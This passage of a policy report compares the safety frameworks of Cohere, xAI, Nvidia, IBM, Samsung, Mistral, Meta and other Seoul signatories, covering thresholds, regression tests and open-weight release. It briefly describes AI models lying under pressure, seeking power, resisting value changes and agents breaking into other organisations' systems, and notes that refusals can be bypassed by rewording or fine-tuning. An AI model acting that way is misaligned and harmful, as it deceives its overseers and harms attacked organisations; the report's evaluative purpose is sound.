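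Researchers at Amazon and the consultancy Nemesys Insights came closest to the whole-chain study that Cohere wanted. Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues (2026), in *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models*, had 527 people with limited relevant education plan attacks, from buying materials to deploying the weapon. Some used an unreleased model and others only a search engine. Experts scored the plans without knowing which tool each person had used. An improvement counted as material only if it was statistically significant and at least a tenth of the scoring range, both for new plans and for revisions of existing ones.

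The researchers found no material uplift for biological weapons, which supports Cohere's position, but they did find it for radiological weapons, which Cohere had given as an example of a speculative risk. Amazon then trained the model against the problem and updated its content filters, and the model no longer exceeded the thresholds when the researchers tested it again. Nobody carried out the plans, so the scores are still expert guesses about what would work. Even so, the study answers much of Cohere's objection to the methods, and Amazon changed the model before release because of the results.

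The start-up Reflection used the same approach on a smaller scale before releasing its Beam model in November 2026. It compared how much Beam and Kimi K3, an existing Chinese model, helped novices plan the reconstruction of a dangerous virus. The trial addressed whether Beam would add to the danger, but it was too small for statistical significance and involved no laboratory work, according to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026).

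Some of the risk is arguably now "observable" outside experiments too. In September 2026, Anthropic announced that it had blocked scientists who used its models "in ways that could support biological weapons development" (CBS News, *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI for possible biological weapons*, 2026). Gounder (2026), in *Anthropic report*, counts five cases. The cases do not prove that anyone was building a weapon, but they involve trained scientists, whom studies of novices leave out.

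### A release test that every version can pass

Cohere considers a model safe to launch when its tests show "no significant regressions compared to our previously launched model versions", and calls this its "bright line". Its Chief Scientist makes the final decision.

Software companies routinely use regression tests, which work well for faults that make a product worse. If a new model writes more biased CV summaries than the old one, the test should catch it. But dangerous abilities usually grow because a model is getting better.

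Suppose a company releases four versions of Tern, an invented model. Each refuses 95 per cent of requests for help with a cyberattack, so it answers 50 out of every 1,000. The share of those answers that work rises with the model's skill.

| Version | Harmful requests refused | Answers that work | Working attacks per 1,000 requests | Regression in refusals? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tern 1 | 95% | 4% | 2 | No earlier version |
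| Tern 2 | 95% | 18% | 9 | No |
| Tern 3 | 95% | 40% | 20 | No |
| Tern 4 | 95% | 68% | 34 | No |

Every new version passes, although Tern 4 gives attackers 17 times as much working help as Tern 1. Tern 1 was fairly safe mainly because it was bad at hacking, since the refusals were never much protection against a persistent attacker. If each rewording of a request has an independent 5 per cent chance of getting through, 20 attempts give a 64 per cent chance of at least one answer.

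Cohere's own models have improved quickly. *Introducing Command A+* (2026) reports that the model scored 25 per cent on Terminal-Bench Hard, a test of agentic coding, up from 3 per cent for the earlier Command A Reasoning. The test does not measure hacking, but a model that is much better at agentic coding is probably also better at some steps of a cyberattack. Under a no-regression rule, the higher score counts simply as an improvement.

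One remedy would be to count working attacks instead of refusals. Tern 2 would then fail, because its count rose from 2 to 9. Cohere's rule allows this, since the company runs private evaluations based on the harms it identifies, which include malware. However, Cohere did not describe such a test. The benchmark it named as an example of its evaluations, BOLD, measures bias in generated text.

The rule also allows safety to decline slowly. If each version refuses one percentage point fewer harmful requests than the last, no single drop may look significant, yet after ten releases the rate has fallen from 95 to 85 per cent. Cohere could prevent this by always comparing new models with its best earlier result, but it did not specify which earlier versions count. A fixed limit, such as Larkfield's ten break-ins out of fifty, would avoid both problems.

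### The Seoul wording on thresholds

Cohere arguably kept its promise. The Seoul text left "severe risks" undefined and allowed thresholds based on the setting in which a model is used. Cohere considered that setting more carefully than most, described four harms and published a rule for release. With published test results, outsiders could check whether a new model had regressed. METR counts Cohere's framework among the twelve published frontier safety policies.

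The case against is stronger. In paragraph II of the Seoul commitments, signatories agreed to set the level at which a severe risk becomes intolerable. Cohere's bright line compares a model only with its predecessors, so if the last model was too dangerous, an equally dangerous successor still passes. The ratings in the table do not set such a level either. Cohere called them illustrative and did not attach a decision to any of them, so moving malware from "low" to "high" likelihood would not change what Cohere does.

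Cohere also described thresholds for catastrophic capabilities as "one approach" in the industry and explained why it had chosen another, so it does not seem to have tried to set them. It also did not promise to stop developing a model whose risks it could not control, as paragraph IV requires, because its rule applies only to launches. Cohere's best remaining defence is the Seoul footnote that limits the commitments to frontier models, but it did not use that defence, and it put the word "Frontier" in the framework's title.

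### Command A+ and open release

Cohere does not appear to have published a second version of its framework. Its *Legal Terms & Policies* page (2026) still lists the framework under AI governance, beside *Building trust in AI* (December 2025), a broader account of the company's governance. Cohere's public stance has also changed little. In May 2026 its chief AI officer, Joelle Pineau, called Cohere "a very low drama company", as quoted in The Star's *Canada's Cohere embraces 'low drama' amid AI giant tumult* (2026).

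Cohere's distribution of its models has changed more. On 20 May 2026 it released the weights of Command A+, a model with 218 billion parameters that can run on two Nvidia H100 chips. It was the company's first model under the permissive Apache 2.0 licence, according to VentureBeat's *Cohere cracks lossless quantization and native citations*. One compressed version had 86,408 downloads in a month, according to Cohere Labs' model card. Cohere has also released *North Mini Code*, its first open-source agentic coding model, which has no direct predecessor to compare it with in a regression test.

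Cohere had released some model weights before the Paris summit, so the assumption of controlled business use was never entirely reliable. It is much weaker for Command A+. According to Cohere's documentation, the Usage Policy applies to customers who use Cohere's own deployments, while the downloadable copy comes under the Apache licence. Someone who downloads the model at home has no employer monitoring their use and can retrain it to refuse less. By Cohere's own method, the likelihood of malware should therefore be rated higher than "low", with the severity still "high to very high".

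Neither the release announcement nor the model card gives any safety results, although Cohere wrote in its framework that it tests new versions for bias and publishes the results. It may have published them elsewhere. The company has shown more interest in its customers' security. It has proposed buying the security firm AISLE, and in *Concerning behavior from a popular open-weight AI model* it warns businesses that untrusted open-weight models can leak data even when businesses host them themselves.

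Command A+ may add little to what an attacker could already do with other downloadable models. Reflection tested this for Beam, using Kimi K3 as the baseline. A similar small trial before Command A+ was released would have suited Cohere's preference for measurable risks.

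## Drafts and partial documents: xAI, Nvidia, IBM and Samsung

When METR listed twelve published frameworks in March 2025, it included Cohere's, which has no thresholds for catastrophic risk, and xAI's, which was marked "Draft" on every page. It also included a method that Nvidia uses to score any of its AI products, from shop cameras to chatbots. In a footnote, METR said that IBM and Samsung had published similar documents, but it left them off the list without explaining why. Any count of how many signatories published a framework depends on which of these borderline documents are included.

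### xAI's placeholders

xAI (2025), Elon Musk's AI company, posted its draft Risk Management Framework on 10 February 2025, the day the Paris summit opened. The draft covered malicious use and loss of control, with a focus on attacks that might kill more than a hundred people or cause over $1 billion in damage. For malicious use, xAI listed six benchmarks and wrote the threshold for each as "X%", followed by an example:

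| Benchmark | Example threshold | Reference score in the draft |
|---|---|---|
| Virology Capabilities Test (practical laboratory skills) | 15% | Best language models 35.4%, expert virologists 22.1% |
| WMDP-Bio (hazardous biological knowledge) | 65% | GPT-4 82.2% |
| ProtocolQA (repairing faulty laboratory protocols) | 50% | Human experts 79% |
| BioLP-bench (finding mistakes in protocols) | 20% | Average expert 38.4% |
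| Cybench (professional hacking challenges) | 30% | Leading model 35% |
| WMDP-Cyber (hazardous knowledge of cyberattack) | 50% | GPT-4 55.3% |

Magic must write evaluations if its model scores high on LiveCodeBench, whereas xAI's thresholds were maximum scores for a model with safeguards already in place. A higher score would mean the safeguards were inadequate. Every example threshold is lower than the reference score beside it, and GPT-4, a model from 2023, would have failed both WMDP tests. A new version of xAI's model, Grok, would probably know at least as much biology as GPT-4, so it could pass only by refusing the questions or by losing the dangerous knowledge in training. That standard would have been demanding if xAI had adopted it, but xAI left the choice of benchmarks and thresholds to "a future version".

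xAI described its plans for loss of control as "not yet fully developed". One proposed test was MASK, which compares a model's answers to neutral questions with its answers under pressure to lie. The example threshold was lying in fewer than half of cases. Other tests would have measured whether a model values power, the spread of systems like itself, or keeping its values from being changed.

The draft also applied only to "future models not currently in development". It therefore did not cover Grok 3, Grok 4 or Grok 4 Fast, which all began training around September 2024, according to the dates xAI (2025) published that December. The first model on xAI's list that the draft could have covered is Grok 4.1, which began training around May 2025.

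xAI had promised to update the draft within three months, which meant by 10 May, counting from the first posting. xAI (2025) repeated the promise in a second posting on 20 February, which also added an exception allowing Grok to answer dangerous requests if the information was easy to find online. Wiggers (2025), in *xAI's promised safety report is MIA*, reported on 13 May that xAI had missed the deadline, as The Midas Project had noticed. xAI released the update on 20 August, more than three months late.

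### From two numbers to none

In the August version, xAI (2025) replaced the placeholders with two figures. Before deployment, a model had to answer fewer than 1 in 20 "restricted queries" about biology and chemistry from an internal test that xAI developed with SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation. It also had to be dishonest less than half the time on MASK.

The first limit improves on Cohere's rule because it stays the same even if a previous model was bad. It is still fairly loose, because an answer rate just under 5 per cent gives little protection against someone who keeps rewording a question. Outsiders also cannot check the result without the test questions. The second limit, which repeats the example from the February draft, is looser still, since a model that lies under pressure 49 per cent of the time passes.

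The later version of xAI's framework set no threshold for any of the six benchmarks in the draft and dropped the tests of whether a model values power. For cyberattacks, xAI set no threshold and relied on training its models to refuse, because outside assessors had found the models less capable than a human professional.

xAI also weakened the consequences. In February, it wrote that safeguards were adequate "only if" the model stayed within its thresholds. In August, it wrote that the need for some safeguards "may depend" on benchmark results. In an emergency, the company "would immediately notify" the police under the draft, but under the new version it "may notify" them if it decides that this is warranted. Both versions allowed xAI to release a model despite a bad benchmark result if the expected benefits outweighed the risk.

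The Future of Life Institute (2025) recorded both figures in its November assessment and found no public framework from three other developers. On 30 December, xAI renamed the document and adapted it to a new California law on frontier AI. It kept the two limits and repeated its plan to add more.

The next version, xAI (2026), took effect on 30 June 2026 and omits both figures. It now covers four risks: CBRN weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control and harmful manipulation. It refers to "risk tiers" and to checking whether a model has reached a threshold, but does not publish the tiers or the thresholds. The company probably has some internally, because it says it follows the safety chapter of the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which, as METR quotes it, calls for tiers that "are measurable".

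The 2026 version no longer gives the public any figures for judging when xAI's rule about stopping applies, but in other respects it is the strongest of the four. The rule itself is firmer. xAI writes that it will proceed with developing, releasing or using a model only if it finds the risks acceptable. This covers development as well as deployment, as paragraph IV of the Seoul commitments requires, and xAI has removed the earlier passage about benefits outweighing a bad result. xAI also promises a full risk assessment at least once a year, and its security goal now includes attackers with state support. It acknowledges that frontier models can already give meaningful help with cyberattacks.

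According to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026), xAI fell from fourth to seventh in the Future of Life Institute's index in July 2026 and received a failing overall grade. The grade reflects much more than xAI's framework, and xAI did not answer the institute's survey.

### Nvidia's risk scores

Nvidia, which makes most of its money from AI chips but also releases models, had published a framework by March 2025, when METR listed it. *Frontier AI Risk Assessment* (Simkin, Pope and colleagues, 2025) sets out the current version, which applies from August 2025.

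Nvidia staff first score a product from 1 to 5 on its intended use, its capabilities and its autonomy. The highest of the three scores becomes its risk category. A text generator for entertainment that only responds to requests scores 1 for use, 2 for capabilities and 1 for autonomy, so it is in category 2 and engineers only have to document their test results. In a hospital, the same model would be in category 3 and need periodic reviews. If it became an agent that acted without its user's approval, it would be in category 5, where an independent committee, such as Nvidia's AI ethics committee, must approve a detailed assessment.

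Nvidia also puts frontier models in category 5, but it is unclear about which models those are. It defines a frontier model as one that "exceeds the capabilities present in the most advanced models", whereas the Seoul definition also includes models that match them. Yet the scoring table puts any model with a "wide-variety of undefined capabilities" in category 5, a description that could fit an ordinary chatbot. Nvidia says it has no frontier models under development.

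Staff can also move a model from category 5 to 4 by testing it for a defined use and technically restricting it to that use. This makes sense, since a model that can only sort invoices is less dangerous than one that will answer anything. But in category 4 the head of a business unit, who may have a commercial interest in the release, approves it instead of an independent committee.

For the detailed assessment, staff score each hazard from 1 to 64:

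Risk = frequency × (duration + speed of onset) × (detectability + predictability)

Frequency runs from 1 to 4, and each of the other factors from 0.5 to 2. A hazard scores higher if it is frequent, lasting, sudden, hard to detect and random. The formula has no term for how many people a hazard would harm, which is a serious flaw in a tool for catastrophic risks.

If a model might help someone start a pandemic, staff could reasonably rate the risk as having a very low probability (1), permanent effects (2), a gradual onset (0.5), difficult detection (1) and random occurrence (2). The score is 1 × 2.5 × 3, or 7.5. If a shopping assistant often misquotes prices, the probability is high (4), the effect transient (0.5) and the onset instantaneous (2), with the same ratings for detection and randomness. The score is 4 × 2.5 × 3, or 30, four times that of the pandemic. Nvidia plays down the exact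 numbers and says that the value lies in comparing risks, but here the scores rank the two risks in the wrong order. The document's worked template also gives disinformation a score of 49, which the published values cannot produce (the nearest possible score is 48).

Nvidia names two severe hazards, cyberattack and CBRN weapons, alongside manipulation and large-scale discrimination. It does not say how capable a model must be in any of these areas for the risk to become unacceptable. It names WMDP as a test of hazardous knowledge but admits that few public benchmarks directly measure frontier risks. It suggests that MoleculeNet, a chemistry benchmark, "could be repurposed" to check whether a model can generate toxic compounds.

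If a model shows frontier capabilities before release, Nvidia will initially limit access to the weights to essential staff. It also mentions "mechanisms to pause development when necessary", but does not say when a pause would be necessary. As a last resort, it would consider withdrawing or deleting a model, though this would do little once the weights were public.

### IBM and Samsung

IBM responded to the Seoul commitments with a news post, *Trustworthy AI at scale*, published on 7 February 2025. The company promised "more details" about how its existing governance "aligns with the Seoul commitments' core objectives". The post mentions IBM's ethics principles, its data management and an October 2024 guide to the responsible use of its Granite models. The guide has four steps, from preparing data to continuous improvement after feedback. Much of the rest of the post lists partnerships,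 toolkits and open-source projects.

IBM writes that it mitigates "a wide spectrum of risks", but the post does not mention weapons, cyberattacks or loss of control, and it sets no threshold or condition for withholding a model. IBM argues that outsiders examine open models and find flaws that the developer can then fix. This is a fair argument about bugs and bias, but it works less well for a model that can help with a biological weapon, since fixing the next version does not change the one already published.

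Samsung's *AI Safety Framework* is five pages long and covers AI that runs on consumer devices. Samsung checks the quality and privacy of its data, then tests each model for toxicity, bias, truthfulness and reliability, and compares it with other models. A red team simulates attacks in an isolated environment. If the tests reveal a vulnerability, developers consider retraining the model or choosing a safer one, and the evaluators plan a second test. This process is more orderly than anything in IBM's post, but Samsung does not name any severe risk or specify what test result would stop a release.

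The document is undated. Samsung's *AI Ethics* page, last updated in June 2026, links the announcement to the Paris summit in February 2025, and METR cited the document the following month. Samsung describes it as fulfilling its promises under the AI Seoul Summit's *Seoul AI Business Pledge* of 22 May 2024, in which technology companies acknowledge their role in fostering the AI industry and supporting social progress. However, the deadline for a safety framework came from the separate Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which Samsung had also signed but does not mention on the page.

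Samsung has a reasonable excuse for leaving out catastrophic risks, because a model small enough to run on a phone is unlikely to be near the frontier. It could have said so in a sentence or two and promised to reconsider if it trained a much larger model.

### What counts as a framework

One possible test is whether a company presented its document as a response to the Seoul commitments. IBM meets this test most clearly of the four, because its document cites the commitments in the opening sentence. Yet METR left IBM out and included xAI, whose draft does not mention them.

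METR's checklist of nine elements does not explain why it left out IBM and Samsung either. In March 2025, METR found only three elements in Nvidia's document: security for model weights, deployment safeguards and a plan for updates. A generous reader could find about as many in Samsung's, which provides for regular evaluations, an internal oversight team and updates when the law changes. METR also credited xAI with capability thresholds when every one was still the placeholder "X%". The most likely reason for leaving out IBM and Samsung is that neither named a severe risk, although METR does not say so.

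In February 2025, The Midas Project applied a stricter standard than METR, checking whether each company had fulfilled every part of the promise. It found that ten of the sixteen original signatories had not, including xAI and Meta, which are both on METR's list. The two findings are compatible because METR was only counting documents.

Paragraph II of the Seoul commitments sets a better minimum: a framework should name a severe risk and describe the point at which that risk becomes intolerable. None of the four documents met this standard at the time of the Paris summit. xAI's barely met it for biological and chemical weapons from August 2025 until the company removed the figure in June 2026.

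| Company and date | Severe risks named | Thresholds stated | Consequence if crossed |
|---|---|---|---|
| xAI: draft 10 February 2025; revised August and December 2025, June 2026 | CBRN weapons, major cyberattacks, loss of control; manipulation added in 2026 | "X%" in the draft; two limits from August 2025; no figures since June 2026 | 2025: model fails the test for deployment, but xAI may decide that the benefits outweigh the risk. 2026: no development or release unless xAI finds the risk acceptable |
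| Nvidia: by March 2025; current version August 2025 | Cyberattack, CBRN weapons, manipulation, large-scale discrimination | Risk categories and hazard scores, but no level of dangerous capability | Committee approval in category 5; restricted access to weights for frontier capabilities |
| IBM: 7 February 2025 | None | None | None |
| Samsung: undated, announced around February 2025 | None | None | None for severe risks; developers consider retraining or replacing a model with known vulnerabilities |

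## Mistral AI and the other signatories that published nothing by the Paris summit

The twelve frameworks METR lists and the documents from IBM and Samsung account for fourteen of the twenty signatories. The other six published no safety framework before the Paris summit: Mistral AI, Inflection AI, the Technology Innovation Institute, Zhipu AI, MiniMax and 01.AI. In December 2025, METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a web page that tracks the commitments, still listed the same six as having published nothing.

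MiniMax and 01.AI signed three days before the summit, so they could hardly have met the deadline. The other four had almost nine months to publish. Mistral's failure to publish matters most, because the company was the only signatory based in the European Union, the summit took place in its home city, and it regularly releases the weights of its largest models.

### Mistral between Seoul and Paris

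Mistral sells AI models and custom systems to businesses and governments. It released at least five open-weight models between the Seoul and Paris summits. Codestral, which writes code, came out eight days after the Seoul commitments, and Mistral Small 3 came out eleven days before the Paris summit opened. Mistral NeMo, Mistral Large 2 and Pixtral Large came out in between. Epoch AI estimates that training Mistral Large 2 took 2.1 × 10²⁵ operations.

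The free licence for Mistral Large 2 and Pixtral Large covered only research and other non-commercial use. That gave Mistral a legal claim against a bank that used either model without paying, but it would not have deterred someone planning a cyberattack. Mistral also could not recall copies of a model once people had downloaded it, and it had not published a threshold for deciding whether a model was safe to release.

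Mistral does not appear to have explained publicly why it missed the deadline. It was still releasing products at the time, and launched phone apps for its assistant, Le Chat, on 6 February 2025. A few days after the summit, The Midas Project named Mistral, Meta and xAI as examples of companies that had not fully kept the promise. This grouping understated Mistral's shortfall, because Meta had published a framework and xAI had published at least a draft.

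Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, had made his doubts about severe risks clear well before the deadline, and the Future of Life Institute has collected several of his statements. In a 2024 interview with the investor Elad Gil, he argued that the discussion of existential risk "is ill defined and has little scientific evidence", and he applied the same criticism to the claim that language models can produce bioweapons. By 2026 he was calling warnings about extreme risks "distraction tactics" and saying that some large companies use them to win regulations that lock out smaller competitors. He thinks the biggest near-term danger is AI's influence on how people think and vote.

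Mensch's doubts about bioweapons risk were respectable in 2024. Peppin and colleagues, one of whom worked for Mistral, reached a similar conclusion that year after reviewing the evidence. But Mistral had still promised to publish a framework, and Cohere, which had much the same doubts, set them out in its own. A framework could also have covered Mensch's own worry, political manipulation, since OpenAI had already written a four-level scale for persuasion. Mistral could have named manipulation as its severe risk, described the level at which it became intolerable, and explained why it left out biology.

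### What Mistral did after the deadline

In July 2025, Mensch joined the heads of other European companies in asking the EU to delay parts of its AI Act by two years. The same month, Mistral said it would sign the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI. Under the code's safety chapter, developers of the most capable models write a safety framework for the EU's AI Office, but they need to publish a summary only if doing so helps manage the risks. Mistral may therefore have an unpublished framework that regulators can read.

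If so, that does not fulfil the Seoul promise to publish a framework. The Future of Life Institute, which gathered evidence until 3 June 2026, recorded that Mistral had signed both the code and the Seoul commitments but had not published a framework. It also found no commitment by Mistral to notify governments of serious incidents. Mistral did not answer the institute's survey.

Mistral is secretive about other subjects too. Stanford CRFM's *Mistral Transparency Report*, from December 2025, scored the company zero on disclosing how it acquires training data, and quoted its statement "We do not communicate on our training datasets". Its silence about safety may partly be habit, although protecting trade secrets is a much better reason to withhold a dataset than a safety threshold.

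Mistral's models have meanwhile become larger and its licences looser. In December 2025 it released Mistral Large 3, which has 675 billion parameters, under the permissive Apache 2.0 licence, according to eWeek's *Mistral 3 Launches for Open AI Era*. For Mistral Medium 3.5, an open-weight model from 2026, Mistral wrote that downstream deployers "bear primary responsibility for use-case-specific safety controls", as quoted by ConductAtlas, a service that monitors companies' policy documents. This is sensible when the deployer is a hospital adding a chatbot to its website, but it fails when the deployer is a criminal, who will not add any controls.

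### The release of Mistral Large 4

In October 2026, Mistral came closest to doing what a framework would require. On the 6th, it opened a preview of Mistral Large 4, a trillion-parameter model, through its own servers. It withheld the weights until the end of the month so that cybersecurity companies, selected partners and state authorities could attack the model first. These testers got a version with less moderation and stronger cyber abilities, which is good practice before an open release.

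Mistral Large 4 was probably trained on a much larger scale than Mistral's 2024 models. The company used 3,800 Nvidia Grace Blackwell chips, which together perform 10²⁵ operations in about a month at 40 per cent of their peak speed.

The testing had two weaknesses as a safety check. On the day the preview began, Mistral announced that the weights would "drop end of this month", and it did not describe any result that would change that plan. It also kept training the model while the testers worked. Stanciuc (2026), in *Mistral releases open weights for its 1 trillion-parameter Large 4 model*, reported on 29 October that three more weeks of reinforcement learning had raised the model's score on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of agentic coding, from 28 to 41 per cent. The testers may have received the newer versions, but Mistral did not say so. If they tested only the preview, they tested a noticeably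 weaker model than the one Mistral released.

The model is good at finding and exploiting software flaws. In the preview announcement, Mistral reported that the model solved 93 per cent of Cybench, or about 37 of the 40 hacking challenges. Twenty months earlier, xAI's draft had set an example limit of 30 per cent for this benchmark.

Mistral presents these abilities as a benefit to defenders. Security teams often have to exploit a flaw to prove it is real before they can repair it, and several leading closed models refuse to help with this. Mistral adds that a company could lose access to a hosted model in the middle of an attack. These are good arguments. Mistral also points out that attackers already get around the safeguards on closed models, but this argument is weaker because the provider of a closed model can notice the abuse and close the account.

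When Mistral released the weights, it reported that the model refused 96.6 per cent of malicious cyber requests, the highest rate it had measured for an open model, compared with 94 per cent for Kimi K3 and 51 per cent for DeepSeek-V4-Pro. A high refusal rate stops casual misuse, but anyone with the weights can retrain the model to refuse less. Stanciuc notes that a compressed version runs on four Nvidia B200 or B300 chips. A small group could rent that hardware.

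Mistral could reasonably have argued that releasing another open model may add little danger if attackers can already download models that are at least as good. In Mistral's own chart of the Artificial Analysis Cyber Index, which measures how well models find, reproduce and patch flaws, Mistral Large 4 scores 51 per cent, while two Chinese models, MiMo-V2.6-Pro and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, score 56 and 57 per cent. Mistral could have set out this argument in a published framework and stated how far its next model could surpass existing open models before it would withhold the weights.

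A week before the preview, Mensch accused unnamed competitors of using the American safety debate as "a cover for the negligence" (Constantin, 2026, *'A cover for the negligence'*). He had some grounds, since AI agents from OpenAI and Anthropic had broken into other organisations' systems that summer. But the day before he spoke, OpenAI had cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model did not meet the company's safety standards. Mistral has not published any standard that could lead it to do the same.

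### Why open weights strain the Seoul commitments

The signatories in Seoul had in mind a developer that keeps control of its model after release. METR examined twelve frameworks and found measures to secure model weights in all but Naver's. For an open-weight model, these measures matter only until release, because anyone can download the weights after that.

Suppose a company called Larkfield sets its trigger at break-ins to ten of fifty practice networks. If a new model breaks into only eight, Larkfield can release it.

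A year later, someone outside the company writes better software for running hacking agents, and the same model scores thirteen. If Larkfield hosts the model, it can retest it, add filters and check customers' identities, but it can do nothing about copies already downloaded if it has published the weights. The score of eight was accurate at the time, but it left no room for later improvements that Larkfield could not prevent or undo.

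The difference is just as large for a model that starts above the trigger. If the model managed fourteen break-ins, Larkfield could still sell access to it, provided the company's filters withstood attack. But those filters run on Larkfield's servers, so they would not protect published weights. To publish the weights, Larkfield would have to make the model itself worse at hacking, for instance by leaving hazardous material out of its training data, and then check that users could not cheaply restore the ability.

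A developer that releases a model openly must therefore assess before release the risks that a developer hosting its own model can monitor over months. Open release can still be reasonable, because most models are too weak to pose a serious danger and outsiders can study a downloaded model more thoroughly than a hosted one. The balance also differs from one danger to another. If attackers can use an open model to find a flaw in a web browser, defenders can use the same model to find it and issue a repair within days. People's vulnerability to a new virus can't be fixed as quickly. A developer could thus accept a fairly high level of cyber ability in an open model and still set strict limits on biological ability.

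### Meta's rule against releasing high-risk models

Meta published its Frontier AI Framework a week before the Paris summit, when it was the best-known American developer of open-weight models. It covered cyberattacks and chemical and biological weapons. Meta described particular catastrophes, such as an automated attack that compromises a well-defended company's whole network, and sorted models by how much they would help someone cause one:

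| Risk level | What the model contributes | What Meta does |
|---|---|---|
| Moderate | No significant uplift towards the catastrophe | Release it with suitable safeguards |
| High | Significant uplift, but not enough to carry out the scenario | Do not release it; limit access to a core research team and work to bring the risk down to moderate |
| Critical | It would "uniquely enable" someone to carry out the scenario | Stop development; limit access to a small number of experts |

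The middle row is the useful one for other open-weight developers. Meta could withhold a model for giving significant help toward a catastrophe, without having to show that the model could cause one. This leaves some of the margin that Larkfield lacked, because a model that gives significant help today might be able to cause a catastrophe once users have improved it.

The rule still had gaps. Meta did not define "significant" with a number. The critical level applied only if a model "uniquely" enabled an attack, so a model could fall outside it, however dangerous it was, if a rival had already released one that enabled the same attack. Two open-weight developers using this rule could each cite the other's model to avoid the critical level. METR also did not credit Meta with a schedule for its evaluations. Meta has since moved to an Advanced AI Scaling Framework, and the Future of Life Institute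 still asks it to make its thresholds measurable.

A better framework for open weights could keep Meta's middle row and add a few rules:

- The developer tests the model after removing its refusals and fine-tuning it for the dangerous task, with a budget that a serious attacker could afford.
- It sets the limit for releasing weights below the limit for hosted access, to allow for improvements that users make later.
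- It compares the model with the tools available at a fixed date, so that a series of open releases cannot keep raising the baseline.
- It hosts the model first, lets outsiders attack it, and tests it again if further training changes its abilities before the weights come out.
- It states in advance which results would keep the weights private.

Mistral already followed much of the fourth rule with Mistral Large 4, and its testers had a less restricted version of the model, as the first rule would require. The last rule would have been the hardest for Mistral to follow, because it had promised customers the weights by a certain date. None of the rules requires a large staff. A developer could write them in two pages, although the tests would be expensive.

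### The other five signatories

The five remaining signatories had little in common besides their missing frameworks:

| Signatory | Releases between the two summits | Since then |
|---|---|---|
| Zhipu AI (now Z.ai) | GLM-4-9B, with open weights, in June 2024; the larger GLM-4-Plus in August | A leading developer of open-weight models, with GLM-5.3 in 2026; listed in Hong Kong in January 2026 |
| MiniMax | MiniMax-01, with open weights and 456 billion parameters, in January 2025 | Further large open-weight models; listed in Hong Kong in January 2026 |
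| 01.AI | Yi-Coder, with open weights, in September 2024; Yi-Lightning in October | Turned to business software, partly built on other companies' models |
| Technology Innovation Institute | Falcon Mamba in August 2024 and Falcon 3 in December, both with open weights | Further small open-weight models in the Falcon series |
| Inflection AI | Inflection 3.0, for businesses, in October 2024 | Sells AI systems to businesses |

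None of the five appears to have published a framework since METR's list of December 2025.

Zhipu AI is the most important of these signatories. Mistral reports that Zhipu's GLM-5.3 effectively ties with Mistral Large 4 as the best open-weight model on Artificial Analysis's index of coding agents. Mistral also found that GLM-5.3 refused 87 per cent of malicious cyber requests. Zhipu has been more forthcoming than Mistral. It answered the Future of Life Institute's survey, and the institute credited it with useful arrangements for responding to incidents and for limiting threats from models it uses internally.

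Zhipu's chief executive, Zhang Peng, signed a statement in October 2025 calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely and the public strongly supports it. None of the corporate leaders of Anthropic, OpenAI or Google DeepMind had signed. Zhipu has published no rule for stopping its own models. That is compatible with Zhang's support for a ban if he thinks only governments can make a pause work, but it leaves the company's own plans unclear.

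MiniMax released the weights of its largest model to date about three weeks before it signed, so a framework written after signing could have affected only its later models.

The Chinese signatories also worked under domestic rules. In December 2024, seventeen Chinese developers signed industry commitments to set up safety teams, red-team their models, protect data and infrastructure, be more transparent and study frontier risks. They did not promise to set capability thresholds or to publish a framework by a set date. Signing would therefore have overlapped with the Seoul commitments without replacing the missing framework. Binding Chinese rules require providers to remove unlawful content, correct their models and report to the authorities, but the Future of Life Institute notes that the duty to report incidents is not directly tied to catastrophic risks.

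The Technology Innovation Institute had moved away from the frontier by the time of the Paris summit. Its largest model in 2023 had 180 billion parameters, and the largest in the Falcon 3 series had 10 billion. Models as small as Falcon 3 were unlikely to give much help with a biological weapon, and the institute could have published a one-page document explaining this.

### Possible reasons for the silence

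None of the six seems to have given a public reason, so any explanation has to rest on what else they said and did.

The best-supported explanation for why Inflection AI and 01.AI published no frameworks is that their businesses changed. In March 2024, Microsoft hired two of Inflection's three founders and most of its staff. Inflection signed the Seoul commitments two months later, and by November its new chief executive, Sean White, had said that it no longer competed to build the next generation of models. 01.AI's founder, Kai-Fu Lee, said in January 2025 that the company would stop training the largest models, and it joined the commitments a month later. Both companies thus promised rules for frontier models when they had stopped making them or were about to. This makes the missing frameworks less worrying, but the signatures are hard to explain except as a gesture of goodwill.

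Disagreement about extreme risks is a well-supported explanation for the missing framework only in Mistral's case. Mensch has spoken consistently for more than two years about exactly the risks that the other frameworks cover. However, he has not publicly connected his statements to the missing document, and his company signed both the Seoul commitments and the EU's code. Perhaps Mistral was willing to sign general promises and deal privately with regulators, but did not want to publish a limit that competitors or campaigners could hold against it. That would fit its conduct, though nothing it has said confirms it. Zhipu's leaders have acknowledged extreme risks, which is evidence against disagreement as the explanation there.

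Distance from the frontier is a plausible reason for the Technology Innovation Institute and Inflection to have published nothing, but it is a poor excuse for Mistral, which had a model near GPT-4's scale in July 2024. Mistral's later publicity makes it even harder for the company to tell regulators that it has no frontier models. In September 2026, according to Constantin, Mensch described the American companies' lead as "not extremely large" and expected Mistral's next generation of models to narrow it considerably. A week later, Mistral said its new model was among the top five in the world for cybersecurity and ahead of closed frontier models in some other fields.

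A shortage of staff explains very little of why these companies published nothing. Magic wrote its policy when it had about 23 employees, and METR offers a free example framework for developers behind the frontier. Inflection, however, had lost most of its staff. MiniMax and 01.AI, the two Chinese companies that signed in February 2025, had no time to meet the original deadline, but by December 2026 they had had 22 months to publish something. The other four companies had had 30 months.

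The Chinese companies may also have published nothing because they rely on the state for safety guidance. The Future of Life Institute found that the safety rating of Zhipu (Z.ai) mostly reflected Chinese regulation and not the company's own leadership, and its reviewers described leaving the whole subject to government guidance as "complete passivity". This is evidence about Zhipu's general approach to safety, but it does not establish why the company promised the British and South Korean governments a framework and then did not write one.

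## How the documents compare on timing, detail and omissions

Two of the smaller signatories, Naver and Magic, published their frameworks in the summer of 2024, months before Meta, Microsoft and Amazon. G42 and Cohere published theirs five days apart in February 2025, but the two documents differ in content about as much as any two signatories' frameworks do.

### Dates and counts

| First published | Signatory | Document |
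|---|---|---|
| 19 September 2023 | Anthropic | Responsible Scaling Policy |
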